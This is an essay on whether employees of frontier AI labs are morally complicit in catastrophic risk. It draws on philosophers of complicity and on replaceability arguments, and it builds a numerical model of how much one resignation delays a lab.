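Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees trains a model that escapes human control and kills many people. Nearly every employee could truthfully say that the lab would have built it without them. If that excuse worked, only a few executives would be responsible, and even they could say that a rival lab would have built a similar model. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly in cases of war, weapons and crime, and they disagree about whether people share the blame for a harm only if they made a difference to it.

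All of their accounts assume that somebody is doing wrong. If building frontier AI is acceptable, nobody at a lab is complicit by helping. The following discussion matters to workers who think or suspect that their lab is doing something wrong.

### Taking part in a joint project

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, thinks that when people act together, each can be accountable for a harm without having made a difference to it or been able to control it. Most people assume that accountability requires both. Peter Levine, who heard Kutz speak on the subject, suggests in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that most of the world's evils probably come from people acting together in this way.

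Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, uses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 as his main example. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed at home. Kutz holds each of them accountable in some form because each had a "participatory intention", meaning he intended to do his part in the group's action. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes Kutz's principle that a participant is accountable for the shared harm "independently of the actual difference I make".

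Workers often say they only do a small technical job. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz thinks that continuing to work with the company makes the engineer complicit, even if he dislikes its aims. In another case, Miriam, who leans toward pacifism, works in a university lab on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes no sense apart from the larger project.

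Kutz also thinks that Miriam can't sustain her excuse psychologically. Pauer-Studer objects that some people rationalise well enough to do so easily. She proposes testing whether a person's account of their professional role is coherent, given the organisation's rules and goals, regardless of how the person feels. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings while serving the organisation that ran the camps. A frontier lab is nothing like the SS, but the test can still apply. A safety researcher can't coherently call herself an independent check on a lab if the lab chooses what she studies, what she publishes and whether anyone acts on it.

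Other philosophers think Kutz dismisses causation too quickly. An airman who changed how or when Dresden burned helped to cause the fire, even if the city would have burned anyway. Some harms also involve no joint project. Fishing crews can empty a sea without intending to act together, and it still seems fair to blame them. The AI race resembles overfishing because OpenAI and Anthropic have no shared plan to speed each other up. Kutz can explain why an employee shares responsibility for what her own lab does, but not why she might share responsibility for how rivals respond.

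### Grading a contribution

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require less for complicity than Kutz does. On their view, a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knows, or should have known, both that she is contributing and that the other person is doing wrong. She doesn't have to join in. Someone who knowingly helps a criminal contributes to the crime without becoming a participant, just as someone who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without becoming a Scout. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, starts from Kutz's principle but widens it to cover knowing participation.

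Lepora and Goodin regard this as a minimum, enough to give a person "a case to answer". How much blame she deserves is a matter of degree. The internet scholar Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes their formula out as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility is zero if the person acted involuntarily or could not have known what she was contributing to, and that makes the total blame zero too. Shared purpose is a separate term, so someone who hates the outcome can still deserve blame for helping to bring it about. The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation, since nobody can measure these quantities. Reagle's term for shared purpose also leaves out how bad the wrong is, with the odd result that cheering on a massacre would add no more blame than cheering on a petty theft.

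The size of a contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. They consider every way the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and ask what proportion of the total depends on this person's act. Suppose a lab could reach a dangerous model by three routes, with relative chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a researcher's technique is necessary only for the last. Her centrality is 0.2. She also contributes more if few other decisions come between her act and the harm, if nobody can undo what she did, or if she helped make the plan. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with another who does a technical job on it purely for pay, and consider both complicit despite the great difference in their roles.

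Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what a person could reasonably have expected beforehand. On their view, a back-up assassin who never needed to fire still made a potentially essential contribution, because the first gun might have jammed. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, raises a difficulty for views of this kind. Suppose a villain collects hundreds of small donations to hire a hitman and receives far more than the job costs, so that one donor's money may never be used. That donor still seems liable for the murder, but Bazargan-Forward doubts that this is because the donation made the murder slightly more likely. He argues instead that people who cooperate can become liable for what others do at their request. This explanation fits a lab's founders, who chose a goal and hired people to pursue it, better than a new employee who takes instructions.

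### Sharing an aim and supplying help

Catholic theologians have worked on a similar problem for centuries. In *Christian Moral Principles*, the theologian Germain Grisez describes an early version, the question of how far a slave could help carry out a master's immoral plans without sinning. He thinks an employee whose company hides dangerous defects in its products faces essentially the same question.

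The usual answer comes from Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian. He distinguished formal cooperation, which means sharing the wrongdoer's bad aim and is always wrong, from material cooperation, which means helping with the act without sharing the aim. Material cooperation is permissible if what the helper does is not wrong in itself and she has a good enough reason, given how serious the wrong is and how closely she assists it. In *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others’ Wrongdoing*, Grisez adds that the helper should consider the size and likelihood of all the bad side effects, including those on herself.

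A person can disapprove of a wrong and still intend it. Grisez imagines the manager of a staffing agency who finds prostitution repugnant. A large client wants escorts as well as ordinary temporary workers, so she arranges for an escort service to supply the escorts to win the rest of the contract. Grisez counts this as formal cooperation because she intends the prostitution as a means to getting the contract. Likewise, a researcher who dislikes the AI race might want her lab to win it so that the profits can pay for safety research. She is then using the race as a means, and if racing is wrong, her good purpose does not excuse her under this doctrine.

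Material cooperation can be wrong too. In *Living a Christian Life*, Grisez gives the example of a gun dealer who learns that a regular customer is a contract killer and keeps selling to him for the profit. He also warns that people who begin by merely helping a wrongdoer often form a relationship with him and start to hope that he succeeds. In this form of ethical drift, the worker's tasks stay the same but her aim changes.

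### Small parts of a very large harm

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known argument that an act can be wrong even if its own effect is too small to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the pain is terrible. The torturers then change their method so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

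Pretraining research often advances through many small improvements. One engineer might cut the cost of a training run by half a percent, which nobody outside the team would notice, but two hundred such savings could give the lab a model it could not otherwise have afforded.

One employee's effect depends on who would replace her and how good she is, so dividing a lab's total harm by its number of employees is misleading. If a lab's work added one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, or 16,000 for each of 5,000 employees. Parfit gives an example that shows the problem with such figures. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that works a lift. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to take her place.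 Dividing the lives saved equally would credit her with 25 if she stays and only ten if she goes, but the miners are saved either way, so ten more people survive if she goes.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described a case much closer to a lab job in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that he isn't keen on them either, but the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. He adds that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push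 the research forward with more zeal.

Utilitarians judge acts only by their results, so they would readily say that George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he objected even more to the idea that it was obvious. Utilitarians would have George treat the convictions he has partly built his life around as one set of preferences among many, and drop them whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce better results. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, because it cuts him off from the convictions that his actions come from. Williams also thought that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, so it matters that George would be developing weapons if he took the job, even though another man will do so if he refuses.

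Consequentialists (utilitarians and others who judge acts by their results) reply that the people the weapons would kill have far more at stake than George does, so refusing for the sake of his integrity looks self-indulgent. They add that integrity can't justify acting on just any commitment, since someone could be committed to making nerve gas. Peter Railton suggested a more accommodating reply in 1984. A consequentialist does not have to calculate at every decision, and people with firm commitments may do more good over a lifetime than people who will drop them for a good enough argument. This supports refusing weapons jobs as a policy. It helps George less, because Williams stipulates that he knows who would replace him, though real applicants are never so sure.

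Williams accepted that consequences sometimes outweigh integrity. In another of his cases, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives from a firing squad by shooting one himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should. Consequentialists seem right that at some point the number of lives matters more than integrity. But George's refusal would do far less harm than Jim's, and its effect on the weapons is much less certain.

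A capabilities researcher who believes that her lab should not exist, and stays only to keep someone keener out of her job, is in much the same position as George. But a safety researcher whose deepest commitment is to prevent a catastrophe may be acting on that commitment by staying, in which case Williams's argument gives her no reason to leave. She would still have to check whether her daily work has much to do with preventing one.

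### What a worker knew, and what she should have found out

The argument for leaving depends heavily on what a worker has learned since joining. Suppose three engineers work at a lab whose latest model has dangerous faults. A colleague has hidden the test results from the first, who has no reason to suspect it. The second could open the safety report but avoids reading it because she expects it to upset her. The third reads the report, believes it, and keeps working on the launch.

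The first engineer is innocent. Lepora and Goodin would hold the second responsible because she could and should have known, meaning that she was able to find out and that doing so was worth the time and effort. Learning more can therefore make a person more blameworthy, but she can't escape blame by refusing to learn. How much someone should find out depends on her job, so a research lead who can see every evaluation has less excuse for not knowing than a receptionist does.

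Few people at frontier labs can claim complete ignorance, since their chief executives have discussed catastrophic risks in public. But a worker can know that experts disagree about a danger without knowing that her work is harmful. She may deserve little blame if she studied the arguments carefully and wrongly concluded that the danger is small, but she is to blame for her ignorance if she reached that conclusion because she looked only for reassurance.

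A worker may also know the facts but misjudge the morality. She might accept that her work adds to the chance of a catastrophe and sincerely think the benefits justify it. Gideon Rosen argues that such a mistake is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier fault that the person recognised at the time, which would excuse many people. Elizabeth Harman disagrees because someone can sincerely hold a false moral view and still care too little about the people she harms. Harman's view is more persuasive here, at least where the worker has heard the objection and dismissed it.

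Even an innocent worker may owe something afterwards. Someone who worked hard for a company without knowing that it cheated its customers has some duty to help repair the damage. A lab engineer who learns too late what a model can do could owe the public an honest account of it, even if she was blameless while she built it.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

A worker may have done wrong even if the catastrophe never comes, just as a drunk driver does wrong even if he gets home safely. Criminal law sometimes punishes people who help with a wrong that never happens. According to *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007), the US Model Penal Code allows a court to convict accomplices even if the person they meant to help never commits the crime.

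A worker's responsibility depends heavily on how one describes the wrong. A catastrophe lies in the future and may not happen, but if the wrong is exposing people to a serious danger without their agreement, the labs may already be committing it and their workers may be complicit.

But nobody can avoid imposing risks altogether. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly meets that condition, since most people benefit from roads and drivers must follow rules and carry insurance. Frontier AI meets it much less well, because most of the people it puts at risk had no say, they don't know how much of the benefit they will receive, and nobody could compensate them for extinction.

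Small risks can add up when they are repeated, so it may not be enough to answer, as many workers do, that the chance of harm is small. Parfit gives the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If each of the many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, then with enough reactors the risk would soon be run a million times. AI companies also repeat their risks with each new model, and several companies are doing so at once.

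A better defence is that delay also harms people. If AI could soon cure major diseases, some people would die waiting for it, and they haven't agreed to wait. This is a serious argument for someone who thinks the danger is very low. It gets weaker as their estimate of the danger rises, and weaker still if they count the future generations that extinction would prevent. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has written that the work reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but put the chance that it is a terrible mistake and immensely harmful at around 25%. Taking that gamble can be reasonable if every alternative is worse, but someone who took it could not claim not to have known the risk if it went badly.

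Eight billion people can't each consent to the risks of AI. The nearest substitute is law made by governments that voters can remove, though it is a poor one for people in other countries. *Living a Christian Life* recommends a simpler test for individuals, the Golden Rule, for deciding when to accept harmful side effects on others. A worker at Anthropic could ask whether she would accept the same risk to her own family, for the same reasons, if OpenAI were the company taking it.

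### A pretraining researcher, a policy officer and a cook

Suppose that a lab is doing wrong by racing to build models it may not be able to control. The pretraining researcher bears the most responsibility of the three, because she takes part in the project, her work is close to its centre, and she wants the training run to succeed. She may even be what Lepora and Goodin call a co-principal, which is worse than an accomplice. A co-principal's acts are part of the wrong itself, while other people only contribute to it. In Reagle's examples, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it, while consultants who install a tracking database for an oppressive regime are co-principals. The pretraining researcher is more like the facial recognition researcher if the harm is that a criminal misuses the finished model. But if the wrong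 is building a model the lab may not be able to control, she is one of the people committing it. A junior engineer who runs other people's experiments deserves less blame than the research lead who planned them, but still deserves some.

The policy officer's share varies most, because the same job title covers very different work. One officer might write the rule that delays a dangerous release, while another persuades legislators to drop a safety bill. The second could weaken safeguards at every lab in the country, which may do more damage than any one improvement in training. Kutz discusses the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda after 2001 arguing that legal bans on torture did not apply. He thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened anyway, but that the torture still taints the lawyers, who tried to provide legal cover for it. A policy officer who writes the public defence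 of a release she privately considers reckless does something similar, even if the lab would have gone ahead without her.

The cook knows that he is feeding people who build dangerous models, so he is complicit by Lepora and Goodin's minimum. But almost no route to a catastrophe depends on his cooking, he had no part in the plan, and he doesn't need to share its purpose. Kutz's reply to Miriam also applies poorly to him because, unlike her weapons research, his work has a point apart from the project it supports. Grisez discusses a very similar case, in which an engineer keeps the utilities running at a hospital that performs abortions, which he believes are wrong. Grisez thinks the engineer may well be justified if he works only to earn a living and to support the hospital's other services.

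Parfit's argument counts slightly against the cook, since the cooks, cleaners and electricians together keep the lab open. But so do the power company and the farmers who supply the kitchen. Grisez points out that grocers help gluttons and taxpayers help fund nuclear weapons, so a rule against all cooperation would be impossible to follow. The cook's contribution is so slight and distant that an ordinary reason, such as needing the wage, justifies it, but the pretraining researcher would need a far better reason.

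### Whether safety work mainly helps the lab scale

The alignment researcher is the hardest of the four to judge, because her work can both reduce harm and add to it. The critics who oppose all lab jobs think it mainly helps the company scale. They cite training with human feedback and scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Plans that rely on scalable oversight need AIs that equal or surpass human researchers, so the lab must build very capable models before making them safe. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, could show engineers how to make models more efficient. The critics add that a safety team helps a company recruit idealistic people and fend off stricter laws.

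*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, provides some evidence for part of this. It compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Many of the safety scores, though not all, rose along with ability, so a lab could report progress on safety when it had only made a more capable model. The study was about benchmarks, so it can't show how much a particular piece of safety research speeds up a lab.

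The critics' claim depends on a comparison they have not made. Suppose an alignment researcher's work cuts the risk from each new model by 10%. If it also leads the lab to build 5% more models, the total risk falls by 5.5%. If it leads the lab to build 20% more, the total risk rises by 8%. Nobody has a good estimate of either number. Car brakes involve the same trade-off. They let people drive faster, but they still save lives as long as they prevent more accidents than the extra speed causes.

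The balance must also differ from one kind of safety work to another. Training a model to be more helpful and less evasive directly improves the product. Testing whether a model behaves well only when it thinks people are watching has much less commercial value, and the results may embarrass the company. The critics accept that labs have published some valuable research of this kind, but they call it too little and too late because the labs put so much more effort into capabilities. That may be true, but it is a different complaint, because safety research can be too small to prevent a disaster without being harmful.

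The point about reputation is harder to answer, because a respected researcher lends her lab credibility even if her results never improve a product. The lab can use that credibility to resist regulation that would do more good than she does. She can limit the damage by saying publicly which laws she supports and how confident she is in the lab's safeguards. If the lab won't let her, she should count the credibility it gains from her as part of the harm she contributes to.

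In the theologians' terms, the alignment researcher cooperates materially if she accepts, but does not intend, that her work helps the company commercially. She then needs a strong enough reason to justify that help, and she has one if her research makes a catastrophe less likely. Lepora and Goodin would add that even when contributing to a wrong is right on balance, the contribution is still bad, and she should not pretend otherwise.

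She can learn a good deal by listing her last five projects and noting who used each result first, whether it delayed or changed a release, and whether anyone outside the lab could read it. If the product team was always the first user and no release ever changed, the critics are probably right about her job. If two of the five led the lab to hold back a model until it had fixed a serious fault, the critics are probably wrong.

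## What one departure changes: replacement, delay and numbers

A capabilities researcher's resignation would change something even though her lab would hire someone else, because replacements take time to find, may be less good, and leave other jobs behind. This matters if she accepts that she shares responsibility for what her lab does but doubts that resigning would prevent any of it. Rough arithmetic can show how much her departure would change and which assumptions the answer depends on.

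### The replaceability argument

The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) sets out the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* with an imaginary graduate called Sophie. If she works for a charity, she saves ten lives a week. If she turns the job down, the charity hires the next-best applicant, who saves nine. Taking the job therefore saves one extra life a week.

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. In his example, Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and donate much of her pay. If she refused the job, someone else would take it, and the company would probably emit just as much carbon dioxide. Because she worries about the climate, her work might even cause fewer emissions than her replacement's would. MacAskill argues that nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people her donations help are better off. He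 limits the argument to what he calls morally controversial careers and rejects it for reprehensible ones, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

In some harmful jobs, a worker hurts people her replacement would not have hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat, for example, will make different trades from her replacement. MacAskill thinks it is still permissible for her to take the job if she doesn't intend the harm and either causes less of it than her replacement would or does far more good with her donations. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

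A pretraining researcher can't simply apply this argument to herself. MacAskill assumes that a charity picks the best applicant, so the replacement is slightly worse at saving lives. A lab also tries to pick the best applicant, but if its models are dangerous, the researcher it prefers will bring the danger sooner than her replacement would, and the better she is at the job, the more harm she adds. She would have to do her work badly on purpose to follow Schindler, which means deceiving her employer and risking the reputation that might have given her some influence.

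### How replaceable people really are

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to found, once used a simple version of the argument as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It corrected this and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). An employer who finds nobody else suitable at the same salary may leave the post empty, and the top candidate may be much better than the next one. Even if someone else would do half of the harm anyway, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". 80,000 Hours also raised a moral objection, similar to the one in the case of George the chemist, that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it.

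Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts to fill. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which he says hires every sufficiently good applicant it can find. If someone turns down an offer, the firm ends up with one fewer employee. Frontier labs may well treat top researchers the same way, since they would be unlikely to offer some of them hundreds of millions of dollars if equally good people were available.

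Even where a firm does limit its hiring, a departure has some effect on the number of people employed. When one person leaves an occupation, employers must raise pay slightly to attract another, and at the higher pay they want slightly fewer people. In the simplest economic model, the occupation shrinks by

demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where the elasticities measure how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. If both respond equally, the occupation loses half a worker for each person who leaves. In a comment under Kuhn's post, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job. Another commenter doubted that firms like Jane Street are an exception. Their standard for hiring must come from somewhere, and it will probably fall when good applicants become scarce, which partly makes up for the person who stayed away.

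The replacement also had another job, or would have taken one. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect", because each person who moves leaves a gap for someone else. *Replaceability with differing priorities* describes a displacement chain and adds up the difference each move makes. If a lab replaces a pretraining researcher with someone from a medical imaging company, the chain extends into medicine, and hospitals may bear some of the loss. If the lab hires from a rival, the rival has the vacancy. If it hires from an outside safety group, the original resignation has taken a person away from safety work.

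People tend to use the replaceability argument selectively. A critic of MacAskill on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog observes that someone can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share that responsibility with others. A lab employee who says that anyone could do her capabilities work should also ask whether anyone could raise her objections in meetings.

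### A delay of 1.8 hours

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has 1,000 researchers, and its rate of progress grows with the square root of that number. Doubling the staff would speed up the lab by only 41%, because the extra people would share the same computers and pursue less promising ideas. One researcher resigns. Her post is empty for four months, and then a successor does the work 95% as well for the remaining 20 months of a two-year period.

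During the four-month vacancy, the lab runs at √(999/1000) of its normal speed, or 0.05% slower, which delays it by 0.061 days. Once the successor starts, the lab has the equivalent of 999.95 researchers and runs 0.0025% slower than normal, which adds 0.015 days of delay over 20 months. In total, the resignation delays the lab by about 0.076 days, or 1.8 hours.

Over 24 months, the lab loses the equivalent of five months of one researcher's work, four from the vacancy and one from the successor's slightly weaker performance. That is 21% of one researcher's work, near the bottom of Todd's range. At the top of the range, 80%, the delay would be about seven hours.

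Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives the square root some support. It uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining inputs, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If computing power is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour. Other researchers' guesses are close to this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers working four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, guesses in a July note that doubling the pace of progress would take researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Replacing the square root with these figures gives a delay of between 1.5 and 2 hours. But the figures are for faster researchers, and extra people help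 less than extra speed because they have to coordinate, so the true delay may be shorter.

Comparing leaving with staying requires a value for delay. Suppose that slowing the lab by a year would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. The resignation slows the lab by 0.076 days, or about 1/4,800 of a year, so it cuts the risk by about 1/4,800 of a point. Suppose also that the researcher could stay and sway a key decision, such as whether to release a model before anyone understands it, and that this would also cut the risk by one point. Staying then does more good if her chance of swaying that decision over the two years is better than about 1 in 4,800.

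An ordinary researcher might not meet that threshold, though it looks low. If there is a one-in-five chance that researchers' objections change the decision, and each of the 1,000 researchers is equally likely to be the one who tips it, her own chance is 1 in 5,000. Someone who sits in the release meetings may have a chance hundreds of times better, so under this model staying is clearly the better choice for her. But nobody can tell by reflection whether her chance is 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 10,000, so a researcher who wants to stay can easily settle on an estimate that meets the threshold.

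On these assumptions, a delay of 1.8 hours lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that reduction would save nearly 17,000 lives on average. So "my leaving would make no difference" is a poor argument even when the difference is too small to observe.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one input at a time moves the break-even point a long way.

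| Change to the model | Delay | Staying wins if her chance of swaying the decision exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 hours | 1 in 4,800 |
| The lab never fills her post | 8.8 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| She is worth 20 average researchers and the lab never replaces her | 7.3 days | 1 in 50 |
| Rivals make up three quarters of the lost progress | 27 minutes | 1 in 19,000 |
| A year's delay is worth five points instead of one | 1.8 hours | 1 in 960 |
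| There is a 60% chance that ethical drift stops her using her influence | 1.8 hours | 1 in 1,900 |
| Ten colleagues without influence of their own follow her | 20 hours | 1 in 440 |

A few researchers may be as hard to replace as the one worth 20. In June 2026 Google's shares fell by nearly 7% in a day after competitors hired John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the protein-folding system AlphaFold, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern language models. 凤凰网's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reports that Hassabis played down the loss and said DeepMind still had the broadest research team in the industry. One day's trading is a poor measure of what two people contribute to research. Both men also went to competitors, so their moves may have slowed Google without slowing the industry. A researcher who leaves in order to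 slow AI down would also have to avoid joining another lab.

But exceptional researchers usually have exceptional influence too. A research lead whose departure would delay the lab by a week might have a 1 in 10 chance of changing a major decision, far above the 1 in 50 needed to justify staying. On these numbers, the case for leaving is strongest for someone who is brilliant at making models more powerful but whose managers ignore her on everything else.

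Rivals can make a delay matter less or more. If another lab is two weeks behind and would build the same dangerous model, a pause of a few hours at the leader changes almost nothing. But if the others mostly copy the leader, slowing it slows them too. Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic gave Chinese developers models to learn from implies that delaying the leader would delay other labs at least somewhat.

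In the row on ethical drift, the researcher has a 40% chance of still wanting to object when the decision comes. If she expected a 1 in 3,000 chance of swaying the decision, she would pass the original test but fail the one in this row. If drift also led her to believe in the race, she might use the trust she had earned to argue for an early release, and her influence would then be a reason against staying.

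The last row is easy to misuse, because followers strengthen the case for leaving only if they did more for the lab's progress than for its caution. A public resignation that persuades ten colleagues to go makes the delay eleven times longer, but the lab also loses any influence those colleagues had over its decisions. If each of them has as much influence as she has, the break-even chance per person stays at about 1 in 4,800.

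### A hundred resignations at once

If 100 of the 1,000 researchers leave together, with the same four-month vacancies and equally good successors, the delay is about 7.8 days. That is only slightly more than 100 times the delay from one resignation, so in this model leaving together adds little to the delay. But real labs would struggle to hire 100 good researchers in four months. If the posts stayed empty for a year, the delay would be about 20 days. Even if half of the researchers left and the lab replaced none of them for two years, it would lose only about seven months.

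These figures leave out bargaining, the most important thing people can do by acting together. If a hundred researchers threatened to resign unless the lab delayed a release by two months, and the lab agreed, they would gain far more time than they would by leaving. The threat works only if they are willing to carry it out.

A mass departure also changes who remains. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave a declining organisation. Suppose 200 of the lab's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about catastrophe. Half of them resign, which delays the lab by about eight days, and only one in ten of their replacements shares their worries. The worried group falls from 200 to 110, or from 20% of the researchers to 11%.

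Whether that is a good trade depends on what the 200 were achieving. If their influence is proportional to their numbers, losing 90 of them removes 45% of it. The exodus then does net harm if the 200 together had more than about a 5% chance of swaying the one-point decision. Opponents of resignation think the chance was clearly higher than that. They believe that if careful people had avoided the labs years ago, the same models would have arrived about a year later, at companies that disclosed less and resisted regulation more.

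People who favour leaving reply that the worried staff may have little influence to lose. Executives decide when to release a model, under pressure from investors and rivals, and may hear out 200 objectors and then do what they would have done anyway. The alarm that Mills reported inside Anthropic and OpenAI had not stopped either company from training more powerful models. People who favour leaving are right that caring about a danger is different from being able to affect it. However, their case would be stronger if they could show that executives also ignored the 200 on smaller matters, such as how long a test should run.

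Worried employees who stay may gradually stop worrying. If 90 of the 200 do, the lab also ends up with 110 worried employees, without even the eight days' delay. Ethical drift and selective exit can produce the same workforce, but outsiders would notice only the resignations.

### What the model omits

The largest omission is what the researcher does next. If she spends the two years helping to write AI law and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an improvement worth one percentage point, that work is nearly five times as valuable as the delay her resignation caused. For most people, then, the important comparison is between their influence inside the lab and outside it, and the vacancy hardly matters. Someone who leaves for an unrelated job gains only the 1.8 hours of delay.

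The model also assumes that she does capabilities work. If she does safety work, her absence mainly delays research meant to reduce the danger, so leaving may increase the danger instead of reducing it. The square-root formula doesn't fit salespeople or recruiters. A recruiter who brings in 50 researchers a year may affect the lab's speed more than any one of them, though another recruiter could probably hire nearly as many.

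It also treats every day of delay as equally good. A day of delay just before the lab trains a model it can't control may be worth much more than a day now, if safety researchers have something useful to do with it. But if a delay creates a hardware overhang, it could do more harm than good. For someone who thinks it would, the 1.8 hours don't count in favour of leaving.

Finally, the comparison covers only results. A researcher who thinks it wrong to help build a dangerous model, even if someone else would build it without her, has a reason to leave whatever the break-even chance is. She can still use the arithmetic to see how much good she would give up by leaving.

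### When AI does more of the research

The model so far includes only work done by people. AI systems now do a good deal of the work, and how this changes the effect of a resignation depends on whether they multiply each researcher's output or replace her.

If AI makes each of the 1,000 researchers ten times as productive, one departure still removes a thousandth of the lab's labour, and the delay is still 1.8 hours. The lab loses ten times as much work while her job is vacant, but it also works ten times as fast. If AI systems instead do the work of 9,000 additional researchers without human direction, she is one worker in 10,000. The delay falls to about 11 minutes, and staying is the better choice if her chance of swaying the decision exceeds 1 in 48,000.

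Google's evidence suggests that its researchers are still needed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts were automated with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. People may do much less than 88% of the work, however, since someone may steer a change in one sentence. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people could still be necessary. His statement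 is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant acceleration, unless much changed within weeks.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. The amount of code tends to overstate gains in productivity. METR's July note considers several ways this measure could mislead: AI may write wordier programs, people may use it for work they previously thought wasn't worth doing, and some may produce code mainly because it is fun.

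A better measure is how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with access to internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

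Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates that a doubling implies roughly ten times as much effective research labour, with wide uncertainty. Some progress comes from using more computing power to train models, so the improvements that researchers find must be arriving two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the labour needed is the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times as much. Her estimate is higher because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve, while as recently as April, Redwood Research had guessed only 1.55.

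Cotra compares the effect to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside. If that is right, AI mostly multiplies what each person can do, and a resignation still delays Anthropic by about the same calendar time as before. That may change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This forecast is shaky because it extrapolates directly from a redacted study, but it would be risky to plan as if it were wrong.

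The delay from leaving now is 1.6 hours over one year, barely different from the two-year figure, because most of it comes from the four-month vacancy. Waiting to resign matters more. If a researcher plans to resign next year to slow the lab, it may no longer need her by then. A group that plans to bargain by threatening to resign may also lose its leverage if it waits.

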